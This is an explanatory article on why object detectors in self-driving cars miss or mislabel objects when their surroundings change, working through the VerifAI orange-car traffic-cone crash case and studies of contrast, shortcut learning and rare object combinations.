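# Context-dependent failures of object detectors in self-driving cars

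## How an object detector works and what a contextual failure is

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label (such as "car" or "traffic cone") and a confidence score. Self-driving cars run detectors on their camera images, and the software that steers and brakes relies on the resulting list. If a traffic cone is not on the list, and no other sensor picks it up, the car will drive as though the cone were not there.

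Engineers train a detector on images in which people have marked the correct boxes around objects, then test it on other images from the same collection. A detector that does well on this test can still have contextual failures, in which it misses or mislabels an object that it finds in most scenes because something nearby is different. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard example, in which a simulated car crashed because its network did not detect traffic cones in front of an orange car.

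### One image, step by step

The network in that simulation was a variant of SqueezeDet, a small detector that several early studies used. Wu, Wan and colleagues (*SqueezeDet*, 2016) designed it for the modest processors that fit in a car. It takes up 7.9 megabytes and processes 57.2 images a second on a desktop graphics card, while a camera typically delivers 30. They trained it to find cars, cyclists and pedestrians, so finding cones requires retraining it with cones as a class.

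The detector first passes the camera image, scaled to 1,242 by 375 pixels, through a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters across its input and computes how strongly each filter responds at each position. The stack outputs a feature map, which is a grid much coarser than the image. Each position in the grid holds a long list of numbers that summarises the patch of image around it. The detector's later stages use only these numbers.

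At each grid position, the network places nine boxes of preset shape, called anchors. A final convolutional layer computes eight numbers for each anchor. Four shift and stretch the anchor to fit any object there, one is a confidence score, and three are probabilities for the three classes. Each image therefore yields 15,048 candidate boxes (nine at each of 1,672 positions), most of which contain nothing of interest.

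The confidence score is the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. On the road there is no true box, so the network estimates the score, as it learned to do in training. The detector then ranks each box by its confidence score multiplied by its highest class probability. For example, a box with a 0.8 probability of containing an object, an expected overlap of 0.7 and a 0.9 probability for "car" would have a ranking score of about 0.50.

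Most detectors then discard every box whose score falls below a confidence threshold, while SqueezeDet keeps the 64 highest-scoring boxes. Wu and colleagues found that the network covered 91 per cent of the objects in their test images with all 15,048 boxes, but somewhat more than 80 per cent with the top 64, so some objects had a good box that ranked too low to be kept.

Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, and a routine called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. For each class, it goes through the boxes from highest score to lowest and deletes any that overlap heavily with one it has already kept.

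An object can drop out at almost any point along this route. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, looked inside two widely used detectors and distinguished five ways of losing one:

- no candidate box surrounds the object;
- the shifting and stretching moves a good candidate off it;
- the class scores favour another class;
- the class scores favour "background", the catch-all for everything the detector has no class for;
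- duplicate removal deletes the well-placed box because a badly placed neighbour has a higher score.

Current driving systems use far more than one camera and one small network. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced a system with 13 cameras, 4 lidars (which measure distance with laser pulses) and 6 radars (Waymo, 2024), and later announced that this generation had begun fully autonomous operation (Waymo, 2026). Many newer detectors are transformers, whose attention layers let distant parts of an image influence one another directly.

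### Right boxes and wrong ones

Whether a box is correct depends on its label and on its place. The usual measure of place is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}$$

If a cone's true box is 40 pixels wide and 80 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 30 × 80 = 2,400 pixels. Together they cover 3,200 + 3,200 − 2,400 = 4,000 pixels, so the IoU is 2,400 / 4,000 = 0.6.

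Benchmarks commonly count an object as found if its box has an IoU of at least 0.5. The cone's box meets that threshold but would fail the 0.7 that Wu and colleagues required in their example of a badly placed car box. The same shift also lowers IoU much more for a small object than for a large one. A shift of 14 pixels takes the cone's box below 0.5 but leaves a lorry's box 400 pixels wide at 0.93.

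Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, sort a detector's errors by overlap and label, with 0.5 and 0.1 as the dividing lines.

| Error | Overlap with a true object | What the driving software receives |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 0.5 or more, object of another class | a well-placed box with the wrong label |
| Wrong position | 0.1 to 0.5, object of the right class | the right label on a misplaced box |
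| Wrong class and position | 0.1 to 0.5, object of another class | a misplaced box with the wrong label |
| Duplicate | 0.5 or more, but a higher-scoring box already covers the object | two objects in place of one |
| False alarm | 0.1 or less with any object | an object where there is none |
| Object missed outright | no box comes near enough to appear in the rows above | nothing |

The term "missed detection" (or false negative) covers more than the last row. It applies to any object for which the detector returns no correct box, so a cone labelled "pedestrian" is both a missed cone and a wrong label. The type of error also does not show which part of the network caused it. Miller and colleagues found that misplaced boxes came mainly from the part that assigns classes, although one would expect them to come from the part that adjusts the boxes.

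To drive safely, a car ultimately needs an object's position in metres. Maps can't provide this for traffic cones, which road crews put out and remove, so the car has to estimate the distance from its sensors. Dhall, Dai and Van Gool (2019) did this from a single camera image in *Real-time 3D Traffic Cone Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They retrained a standard detector on cones, used a second network to find seven landmark points on each detected cone, and computed the position from the cone's known shape and size. Their estimates were off by 0.5 metres for cones 10 metres away and by 1 metre at 16 metres.

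A box can pass the IoU test and still give the wrong distance to the object. Suppose a simple program estimates distance from the height of the box alone, and the detector returns a box 60 pixels high for a cone that is 80 pixels high in the image. The IoU is 0.75, high enough to count as correct on most benchmarks. But the estimated distance is inversely proportional to the box's height, so the program would place a cone that is 15 metres away at 20 metres.

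Two ratios summarise performance over many images. Precision is the share of the returned boxes that are correct; recall is the share of the objects present that the detector found:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct boxes}}{\text{all boxes returned}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct boxes}}{\text{all objects present}}$$

If a set of images contains 100 cones and a detector returns 90 boxes labelled "cone", of which 80 are correct, its precision is 0.89 and its recall is 0.80. Lowering the confidence threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision. Benchmarks therefore plot precision against recall across all thresholds and report the area under the curve, called average precision.

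That single number combines all kinds of error, which is why Bolya and colleagues separated them. It also averages over scenes. If one cone in a thousand stands in front of an orange car, a detector that misses every such cone loses only a tenth of a percentage point of recall, which is too little to notice in a benchmark table.

### Context, rare configurations and systematic errors

Researchers use the word "context" in several senses. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 265 publications, collects definitions that range from the time of day to relations between objects, and includes even the object's own appearance in its local context. For studying failures, it is more useful to define context narrowly, as everything in the scene other than the object to be detected. This includes the background, neighbouring objects, the lighting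 and the place. Some of it is local, like the car directly behind a cone, and some is global, like the fact that the scene is a motorway.

A rare configuration is a combination of ordinary scene features that seldom occur together in the training or test data. Orange cars, cones and broken-down cars are each ordinary, for example, but the data may lack a scene that combines all three. Five features (such as the car's colour, heading and distance) with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations, while Wu and colleagues had 7,381 labelled images to divide between training and testing. In *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024) produce test images artificially because a test set of real photographs will not contain every combination that is rare but possible.

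A systematic error is one that recurs across most images sharing a describable set of features. A single missed car is weak evidence of a systematic error, because an irrelevant detail of that image may have caused the miss. Boreiko and colleagues therefore generated nine versions of each scene, keeping the chosen features constant and letting the rest vary. They scored the detector on the median of the nine, so an error affects the score only if it occurs in most of the versions.

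A contextual failure is a detection error that appears or disappears when the context changes and the object does not. Researchers can test for one by changing only the object's surroundings and checking whether the detector's output changes. Contextual failures are not always systematic, since one odd background may cause a single miss. If a detector misses most cyclists seen from behind on any road, the error is systematic but not contextual, because it doesn't depend on the surroundings.

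Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, ran this test on five detectors, three of them transformers. In one experiment, they took photographs containing a single labelled object and replaced the background with a photograph of another place that contained no detectable objects. Missed detections per image rose by 90 to 227 per cent across the five detectors, while false alarms fell by 33 to 61 per cent. In strange surroundings, the detectors typically returned fewer boxes, and the missing ones included many that had been correct.

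Average precision can hide a drop in the number of boxes a detector returns. When the new background was a plain colour, one detector's average precision rose by about 5 per cent, although all five detectors returned at least 9 per cent fewer boxes.

It is hard to hold an object fixed while changing its surroundings, and on a real road nobody can change just one thing. An object cut out and pasted into a new scene keeps its pixels, but it also keeps the lighting of the original scene, and its outline may show. Zlotnikov and colleagues got the same trends when they varied how they blended the edges, so the outline is an unlikely explanation. A simulator can repaint one car and leave the rest of the scene unchanged, but the detector then sees a synthetic world.

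Whether an object counts as detected also depends on the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, a drop in score from 0.26 to 0.24 turns a detection into a miss, even though little has changed inside the network. A careful test therefore records the scores as well as which objects were detected.

### Failures that look similar

Crafted adversarial inputs are images that an attacker has altered by computing which changes will most disturb the network, usually while keeping them too small for a person to notice. Zlotnikov and colleagues cite work in which such an attack made detections vanish by altering only the background. Such a failure would pass the test for a contextual failure, so the test must also require that the new surroundings are ones a car might encounter without anyone having designed them to mislead it.

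Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) made a similar distinction in *The Elephant in the Room*. They pasted an ordinary object, such as an elephant, into an ordinary photograph and moved it around. At some positions the detector missed the elephant, and at others it lost or relabelled objects elsewhere in the photograph. They found these failures by scanning over positions, without optimising anything.

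Missing an object because the detector was never trained on its class is not a contextual failure. The original SqueezeDet, for example, returns no box for a traffic cone because it was trained to treat cones as background. To distinguish the two kinds of miss, one can check whether the detector finds the object in its most usual surroundings. If it still returns no box, the surroundings are not the cause.

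Fog, a dirty lens and motion blur degrade the image of the object itself, regardless of the background. Separate benchmarks measure the effects of noise, blur and bad weather, and Jamali and colleagues also list adverse imaging conditions separately from objects out of context. Lighting is harder to classify because it is part of the scene but also changes the object's pixels. A detector that misses cones at dusk may do so simply because the contrast is too low.

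An object partly hidden by its neighbour is the hardest case to classify. In one pair of generated images from Boreiko and colleagues, a small detector (YOLOv5n) gave a partly covered blue car a 32 per cent score for "car", but the score fell to 0 when slightly more of the car was covered. Under a strict reading of the definition, this is a contextual failure because the blue car itself had not changed and its neighbour is context, but less of the car was also visible in the second image.

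In tests on 29 photographs, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the pasted object noticeably disturbed the detection of the original objects at 20.6 per cent of the positions they tried. The figure fell to 6.7 per cent when they excluded positions where the pasted object covered more than a fifth of any original object, and to 4.5 per cent when they excluded those where it covered any part of one. Covering the original objects therefore accounts for much of the effect, but some of it remains when nothing is covered.

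To test whether a failure in a single scene is contextual, one can cover the same part of the object with different things. If the detector misses the blue car behind a grey rectangle as well as behind another car, too little of the blue car was visible, but if it misses it only behind the other car, the failure is contextual.

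## The traffic cones in front of an orange car

The orange-car crash comes from a demonstration of VerifAI, software that Dreossi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built to test systems that contain neural networks. They started from the problem that it is extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to define exactly what a correct detection is for every possible image. It is much easier to state what the whole car must do, such as keep clear of the cones. They therefore put a detector in a simulated car and searched for scenes in which the car broke such a rule.

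### The car and its task

A broken-down car and some traffic cones block the road, and approaching traffic reaches the cones first. The scene runs in Webots, a commercial robotics simulator. According to VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies*, which explains how to rerun the case, the scene has three cones and is set in a model of downtown Berkeley.

The car under test has to steer round the obstruction. It first follows its lane, using conventional image processing to find the painted lines. Meanwhile, a neural network based on SqueezeDet, which the researchers trained to find cones, estimates how far away the cones are. When the estimate drops below 15 metres, the car changes lanes, then goes back to following the lines.

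Dreossi and colleagues describe no lidar, radar or second camera that could also have detected the cones, so the decision to change lanes depends only on the network's estimate of the distance.

The car must always keep a minimum distance from the cones and must not overshoot while changing lanes. The researchers wrote this requirement in metric temporal logic, a formal notation for how quantities must behave over time, so that a program could check every simulated drive.

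A search program then made small changes to the starting scene, guided by how close each drive came to breaking the requirement. It could vary the positions and orientations of all the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the cruising speed and reaction time of the car under test.

According to VerifAI's tutorial, the reaction time is included because the network can be thought of as warning a person in the car, who needs a moment to respond. On that reading, the case is about assisted driving as much as driverless cars.

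Another page of VerifAI's documentation, *Basic Usage*, gives example code for searching the same kind of scene. The code varies the cruising speed from 10 to 20 and the reaction time from 0.7 to 1.0, both without units, and can move the cones by up to 0.25 in each direction. The page doesn't state that the 2019 experiment used these values, so they are only a rough guide to how small the changes were.

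### Two accounts of the crash

The search found scenes that led to faulty driving, and Dreossi and colleagues used one with an orange car as their example. They described it differently in the two versions of their paper. In the February 2019 preprint, they wrote that the network could not detect the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the lane change began too late. In the version published later that year, they wrote that the network detected the orange car instead of the cones, so the lane change began too early.

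Seshia, a co-author, later returned to the scenario in a workshop talk, *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2021), and analysed a failure in which the network estimated a distance of 14.5 metres when the true distance was 30.

| Account | What the network did | Lane change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreossi and colleagues, preprint | did not detect the cones | began too late | the car hit the broken-down car |
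| Dreossi and colleagues, published paper | detected the orange car instead of the cones | began too early and remained incomplete | a crash; the text does not name the object hit |
| Seshia, slides | estimated 14.5 metres when the true distance was 30 | an estimate below 15 would start it too early | a violation of the controller's assumptions |

The published paper does not explain the change. The researchers may have corrected their interpretation of one simulation or described two different ones. The published account is better to cite because it is later and peer-reviewed. Seshia's numbers also fit the published account, since an estimate of 14.5 metres would make the car start changing lanes at twice the intended distance. But the slides do not identify the failure as the one in the paper, so the 30 metres may come from another run.

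According to the picture's caption in both versions, the network "misclassifies" the cones because of the orange vehicle in the background. That would mean it labelled the cones as something else, but the preprint's text describes it as not detecting them at all. The published text suggests that the network instead labelled the car as cones, because a box correctly labelled "car" would not have given the controller a distance to any cone.

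If the detector draws no box, the controller would not react, whereas a box around the wrong object would make it react based on the wrong distance.

### From the detector's error to the crash

The preprint's version is easier to follow. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour). It covers the last 15 metres before the cones in 1.5 seconds, and each 0.1 seconds of delay uses up 1 metre. If the network first reports the cones at 10 metres instead of 15, the delay is half a second. With a reaction time of 0.7 seconds, the car travels another 7 metres before it starts to turn. It then has 3 metres left, instead of the 8 it would have had with detection at 15 metres.

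Missing the cones in a single image would do little harm, because at 30 images a second the self-driving car moves only a third of a metre between images. The network would have to miss them in about 15 consecutive images for the car to travel 5 metres without detecting them. A contextual failure can last that long because the orange car stays behind the cones as the self-driving car approaches.

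The preprint's account also implies that the network eventually estimated a distance below 15 metres before the crash, either from the cones or from something it mistook for them. The lane change was late, but the controller starts one only when the estimated distance falls below that threshold.

It is less obvious why changing lanes too early should cause a crash, since a human driver who saw the cones from far away would usually move over in good time. Dreossi and colleagues write only that the early start led to an incomplete lane change. The controller's design may explain why, though neither source confirms this. In Seshia's diagram, the controller returns to lane keeping once the lane change is complete. If the manoeuvre is designed for cones 15 metres away but starts when they are 30 metres away, the controller may go back to lane keeping while the cones are still ahead and the car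 is not fully in the other lane.

The estimate of 14.5 metres also needs explaining. The orange car is behind the cones, so an accurate estimate of the distance to the car would have been longer than the distance to the cones and delayed the lane change.

A mistake about size could produce the opposite error. If a program judges distance by the height of a box and mistakes a car for a cone about half as tall, it would place a car 30 metres away at only 15 metres. That is close to Seshia's figure, but the match may be a coincidence, because Dreossi and colleagues do not describe how their network estimated distance.

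In either account, the detector's error causes a crash only because the controller relies on the estimate. Seshia therefore says the system could be repaired by redesigning the controller around different assumptions or by retraining the network on images of the failure.

### How much one scene can show

The case shows that a simulated car can crash in a scene made entirely of ordinary things, and that a program can find such a scene automatically. Nobody had to guess in advance that orange would cause trouble, but the researchers had to include the car's colour among the features the search could change. The search could not have discovered a problem with the time of day, for example, because that was not one of those features.

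The evidence that the car's colour caused the failure is weaker than the caption suggests. The search could change positions, orientations, speed and reaction time as well as colour, so the car in the failing scene might have been orange by chance. Neither version of the paper reports rerunning the scene with only the car's colour changed. The preprint makes a general claim about orange cars, while the published text describes only the one example.

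The range of colours searched also affects which failures are found. In VerifAI's example code, three numbers set the colour of the broken-down car, with ranges of 0.5 to 1, 0.25 to 0.75 and 0 to 0.5. If they stand for red, green and blue in the usual order, the middle of the range is a brownish orange, and the range excludes white, black, silver and bright blue. A search with these settings would probably find failures with orange or brown cars whether or not other colours were safer. The experiment in the paper may have used a wider range.

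Some crashes in this scenario may have nothing to do with the detector. If the speeds in the example code are in metres per second and the reaction times in seconds, a car at the top of both ranges travels 20 metres before it responds. It would reach the cones before starting to turn, even with a perfect estimate of the distance. If the speeds are in kilometres per hour, the same car travels only about 5.6 metres, leaving more than 9 of the 15 metres. Counting the crashes that the detector caused would require comparing its estimate with the true distance in each run.

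Dreossi and colleagues do not give a failure rate for orange cars or cars of any other colour, or say how many drives they simulated in this scenario. They do report that in another experiment in the same paper, a network balancing a pole on a moving cart failed in 38 of 1,000 runs. A similar count for the cones would still not give the failure rate on real roads, because a search that concentrates on likely failures finds them more often than random sampling would, and real traffic has its own mix of car colours and positions.

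The result also comes from one small network tested on synthetic images. The paper does not describe the images used to train the network on cones, so it is unclear whether they included any orange cars. If they did not, the crash may be due to that gap in the training data, and a detector trained on images with orange cars might avoid it.

The paper also does not show what went wrong inside the network. The cones may have blended into the car behind them, since traffic cones are usually orange too, but the researchers did not test that explanation against others, such as an unusual angle or a cone in an unfamiliar position.

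The researchers also invented the scene, and they cite no real accident involving cones and an orange car. For a separate experiment in the paper, they recreated a real collision from March 2017 in Tempe, Arizona, in which a person turning left hit a self-driving car. Stopped traffic had hidden the two vehicles from each other.

### How the example has been used since

The researchers released the case with their software, so others could run it. Dreossi and colleagues' own copy of the paper carries a badge from the conference committee that evaluates such software, with the words "consistent", "complete", "well documented" and "easy to reuse". The badge covers the materials supplied with the paper and is not evidence that the finding holds for other detectors or on real roads.

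The case then became a tutorial in VerifAI's instructions, which starts with a scene containing a silver broken-down car and lets the search vary the car's colour along with the other features. By default, the program runs 20 simulations of about 16 seconds each. It lists a run as unsafe if the self-driving car hits the cones, whereas in the preprint's example the self-driving car hit the vehicle behind them.

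The exercise is now harder to repeat because it requires the 2018 version of Webots. According to the tutorial, users should be able to adapt it to newer, open-source versions, mainly by regenerating the files that describe the simulated world. They could then also swap in a current detector and check whether orange cars still cause problems.

In his 2021 talk, Seshia used the scenario to explain how a search can expose a failure and how engineers might respond to it. He then used a different scenario, in which a car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, to address whether safety violations found in simulation carry over to the real world. He presented no track test of the cones.

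Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) applied the method to aircraft in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, using VerifAI to find failures in a system that steers planes on the ground and to retrain its network.

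## Why surroundings change what a detector reports

Dreossi and colleagues found a scene in which cones and an orange car led to a crash, but they did not test why the network failed. The cones may have contrasted too little with the car, or pixels from the car may have affected the numbers the network used to classify the cones. The network may have learned to rely on whatever usually surrounds cones, or its training images may have included too few cones near orange cars. The detector may also have produced a good box for a cone and then deleted it as a duplicate. Several of these causes can act in the same image.

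### Low contrast

The early layers of a convolutional network respond mainly to differences between neighbouring pixels, so an object's outline is faint wherever its colour matches the background. For example, a cone with red, green and blue values of 230, 110 and 40 differs from grey tarmac (120, 120, 120) by 110, 10 and 80, or 200 in total. It differs from an orange car (215, 115, 45) by 15, 5 and 5, or 25 in total. The cone's outline is therefore an eighth as strong against the car and easier to lose in shadow or camera noise, although any white bands on the cone would still stand out.

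A strict test of camouflage would change only the contrast between an object and its background. Measurements on emergency vehicles come fairly close, because flashing lights change a car's colours in the image without moving the car. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) mounted blue and red emergency lights on a white Honda Civic. They filmed it with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on, and ran four common detectors on every frame.

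The detectors' confidence that they had found a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off. With the lights on, it varied widely and sometimes fell below 0.4 for three of the detectors. One detector, SSD, gave the car a score of 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

In a recording from another camera, all four detectors' scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, matching the flash rate that a light sensor measured from the lamps. The effect also depended on the pattern of the lights. One detector, Faster R-CNN, lost few detections under blue lights, but its score was below 0.4 in a fifth of the frames under red and blue lights.

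The problem was worse in the dark, where the same detector's lowest score was 0.59, compared with 0.95 in bright daylight. Feldman and colleagues also tried three programs that track objects from frame to frame, and none made up for the lost detections.

They attribute the lower scores to glare, which changed the distribution of colours on the car. This shows that a change in colour can lower a detector's scores, but it does not test camouflage, since glare can also cover parts of the car. The lamps were on the car, so they changed the car's pixels as well as its surroundings.

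Feldman and colleagues did the study in response to 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. They had no access to Tesla's detector, so their results may not explain those crashes. Driver distraction was a primary cause of the crashes.

### Pixels from outside the box

A detector does not cut an object out of the image before classifying it. Each position in the feature map depends on a patch of the image called its receptive field, which grows with every layer. If layer $l$ has filters $k_l$ pixels wide that move in steps of $s_l$, the width of the receptive field after $L$ layers is

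$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

In a convolutional network with eight layers of filters three pixels wide, where the first four layers move in steps of two and the rest in steps of one, each output can draw on a square of the image 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + (4 × 32) = 159 pixels wide, called its receptive field. A cone 40 pixels wide and 80 high fills about an eighth of that square. The rest shows road, other cones and the background, although pixels near the centre usually affect the output more. In a transformer, attention can bring in information from anywhere in the image.

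Rosenfeld and colleagues demonstrated this mixing in 2018 with a photograph of a partly visible cat that a detector had labelled "zebra". Blacking out everything outside the cat's box did not change the label. When they also blacked out the non-cat pixels inside the box, the label became "cat". They then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label changed to "dog". So background pixels both inside and outside the box could change the label, at least in this one photograph.

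They looked for the same influence in ordinary scenes by pasting objects into photographs, typically at about a thousand positions in each. In one living room, the detector labelled a pasted elephant "chair" at one position and stopped detecting a cup or some books when the elephant was at others.

When a pasted object changed the detection of objects it did not cover, the change was usually slight. Rosenfeld and colleagues counted 22.4 per cent of positions as disturbed when they required the boxes from before and after pasting to match almost exactly, but only 4.5 per cent when they allowed a looser match.

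*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced D-RISE, a method for mapping which parts of an image a detection depends on. D-RISE typically makes 5,000 copies of an image, hides a random half of each and runs the detector on all of them. In each copy, it finds the box most similar to the original detection, based on overlap, class probabilities and, if the detector gives one, the score for containing any object. Regions that tend to be visible when the similarity is high count as important.

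In tests with D-RISE, two detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, usually relied on the object itself. For one of them, YOLOv3, the point D-RISE rated most important was inside the object's box in 97 per cent of detections and on the object itself in 85 per cent. But the detectors sometimes relied on surroundings. They used ski poles to find skis, and the tap above a sink to find the sink, although the tap lay outside the sink's box.

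### Usual companions and places

A tap helps a detector recognize a sink because sinks usually have one. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a network learns to rely on something that predicts the right answer in its training images but is not part of the object. The shortcut fails when the object appears without that cue.

Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately gave a detector a shortcut, a cue it could use in place of the object's own features. They put a coloured dot on a corner of the bounding box around every fire hydrant and stop sign, then trained YOLOv3 on the altered images. On unaltered test images, its average precision fell by 11 per cent for hydrants and 13 per cent for stop signs, with no loss for other classes. When they moved the dot away from a hydrant, the detector reported a hydrant where there was only background, or labelled the real one "bottle".

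Such shortcuts also occur naturally in ordinary photographs. In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) counted 2,209 images of skis with a person in a version of COCO, and only 29 of skis without one. They trained a network to name the objects in each image and tested it on the 20 categories whose recognition depended most on another object being present. Its mean average precision was 66.2 when that other object was present and 24.5 when it was absent.

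*[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), a reproduction, found similar gaps for attributes of animals. The score for "forager" was 95.5 with the usual companion attribute and 30.9 without it, compared with 96.6 and 33.6 in the original.

These networks did not output boxes, and their training labels did not include each object's location, so nothing in training tied the word "skis" to the right pixels. Detectors learn from marked boxes, so they should rely less on the objects that usually appear alongside the target. Images without those companion objects may also be harder for other reasons. For example, Singh and colleagues note that skateboards photographed without a person appear from more varied angles.

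They wrote the network's score as the sum of a part for the object and a part for its context. A simplified version for a detector's confidence is

$$\text{confidence} = \sigma(\text{object part} + \text{context part}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a cone at a medium distance contributes 1.0, familiar surroundings add 1.0, and an orange car subtracts 1.5. In familiar surroundings the sum is 2.0 and the confidence 0.88. In front of the orange car the sum is −0.5 and the confidence 0.38, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 returns no box. The cone's own contribution has not changed, and alone it would give 0.73, which is enough for a detection.

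| Cone | Object part | Familiar surroundings (+1.0) | No context (0) | Orange car (−1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close | 4.0 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| medium distance | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| distant or half hidden | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

These invented numbers show why the same surroundings can matter a lot for one cone and hardly at all for another. Real networks do not keep the two parts so separate, and Singh and colleagues had to train theirs specially to divide them.

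Newer detectors still depend on familiar company. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured how strongly two kinds of object, $a$ and $b$, go together using normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

$$\text{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}}{-\log p(a,b)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of images that contain $a$, and $p(a,b)$ is the share that contain both $a$ and $b$. The result is 1 if $a$ and $b$ always appear together, 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts, and −1 if they never do. If each appears in 10 per cent of images and both appear in 5 per cent, the result is about 0.54.

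One study compared COCO photographs of objects with typical and atypical companions. Co-DINO, a transformer detector, scored 9.5 points lower in average precision when the companions were atypical, and a larger version scored 5.4 points lower. The study also tested Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, which looks for whatever a user describes in words instead of a fixed list of classes. Its score fell from 57.7 to 51.4. *Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026) also reports notable drops for open-vocabulary detectors when the context changes.

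Real photographs with unusual accompanying objects may be harder for other reasons, so Gairola and colleagues also generated 5,523 artificial scenes. As the number of accompanying objects rose from zero to four, Co-DINO's score fell by 5.3 points when those objects were typical and by 10.6 when they were atypical.

People still found the scenes easy. In a check on an early version of the set, they correctly named the main object in 98.3 per cent of scenes where it was alone and 97.3 per cent of scenes where it was with objects that never appear with it in COCO's training images. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 98 to 67 per cent.

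Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted 36,335 objects in unaltered photographs into five groups by how strongly each kind of object is associated with the kind of place shown. The five detectors they tested did best on the middle group. Compared with that group, the detectors missed 29 to 66 per cent more objects in the least typical places and 8 to 23 per cent more in the most typical ones.

Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow expectations about familiar places, such as where an object should stand or how large it should look, and fail when a scene meets only some of them. Clutter could also explain the failures, since a typical kitchen is full of small, partly hidden objects. In either case, the example above, in which the score rises steadily with familiarity, is too simple to describe how places affect detection.

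They also found that detectors lost objects mainly by failing to produce a well-placed candidate box, rather than by giving one a low score. When they pasted objects into the least suitable backgrounds, the share with any well-placed box, however low its score, fell by 22.5 per cent. For objects that still had one, the average score fell by only 3.3 per cent. Lowering the confidence threshold would therefore recover only some of the missed objects.

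On roads, detection also depends on where an object is in the picture. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to paint unusual objects onto street photographs. They repeated this with different objects and settings, and the detectors tended to miss objects in the same scenes each time.

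In one experiment, researchers placed objects at random points on the road, making 2,000 versions of each selected scene. Grounding DINO's misses clustered in certain areas, which differed from scene to scene, even when the object was always a robot. But moving an object changes both the surface behind it and its relation to the rest of the scene, so the experiment doesn't show how much low contrast and learned expectations each contributed to the misses.

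The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. In one set of 3,539 images, Grounding DINO missed 16 per cent of the painted objects when Mütze and colleagues prompted it with "object" and 54 per cent when they used "something on the street".

### Competition between overlapping boxes

Rosenfeld and colleagues describe how duplicate removal might let a small change in one part of an image affect objects some distance away. Suppose the detector finds object A and deletes an overlapping box for object B as a duplicate. If something now covers part of A and lowers A's score, B's box survives and may in turn delete the box of a third object.

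They suggested this explanation but did not test it by switching off the removal step. Petsiuk and colleagues found a similar hint when they applied D-RISE to a backpack that a detector had missed. The saliency map still marked the straps as important, so the network had responded to them, and the backpack may have been discarded at a later step such as duplicate removal.

Duplicate removal cannot be the main reason why detectors miss objects in strange surroundings. DETR-type transformers learn to return one box per object and normally have no duplicate-removal step, yet the three that Zlotnikov and colleagues tested also missed many more objects there.

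Duplicate removal also explains the missed cones poorly. SqueezeDet removes duplicates within each class, so it would not delete a box labelled "cone" because of one labelled "car". Even if the network labelled the car as a cone, the two boxes would be too different in size to count as duplicates. A cone's box of 40 by 80 pixels inside a car's box of 400 by 150 gives an IoU of 3,200 / 60,000, or about 0.05. If two cones were close together, duplicate removal could delete one of their boxes, but the other would remain.

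### Too few examples of the combination

Training adjusts a network to reduce its total error, and rare combinations of object and surroundings contribute little to that total. In Singh and colleagues' data, only 1.3 per cent of the images with skis had no person in them. A network could learn to report skis only when a person is present, and its training error would barely increase. Scarcity is therefore often the reason a network learns a shortcut, which makes it hard to separate the two as causes of a failure.

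Singh and colleagues made errors count ten times as much on the rare images that show an object without its usual companion. The score on those images rose from 24.5 to 30.4, still far below the 66.2 that the original network reached when the companion was present. Extra weight adds no information, so the network still has only 29 images from which to learn what skis look like without a person.

More training data does not necessarily help if the mix of examples stays the same. Gairola and colleagues compared two similar image classifiers, one trained on 400 million image-caption pairs and the other on about 2 billion. The gap between objects shown with typical companions and those shown with atypical ones was 9.5 points for the classifier trained on the smaller set and 11.0 points for the one trained on the larger set.

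A detector can also perform nearly as well as usual on combinations of objects missing from its training data. In the generated scenes, Grounding DINO scored 92.4 on objects paired with others that never appear with them in COCO, close to its average of 93.3 for typical scenes. It was trained on much more data than COCO, so it may have seen some of those pairs elsewhere.

A direct test would be to train several copies of a detector on training sets that differ only in how many images show the combination, then count each copy's misses. For the cones, that means varying how many orange cars appear behind them while keeping the total number of orange cars the same.

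### The benefits of context

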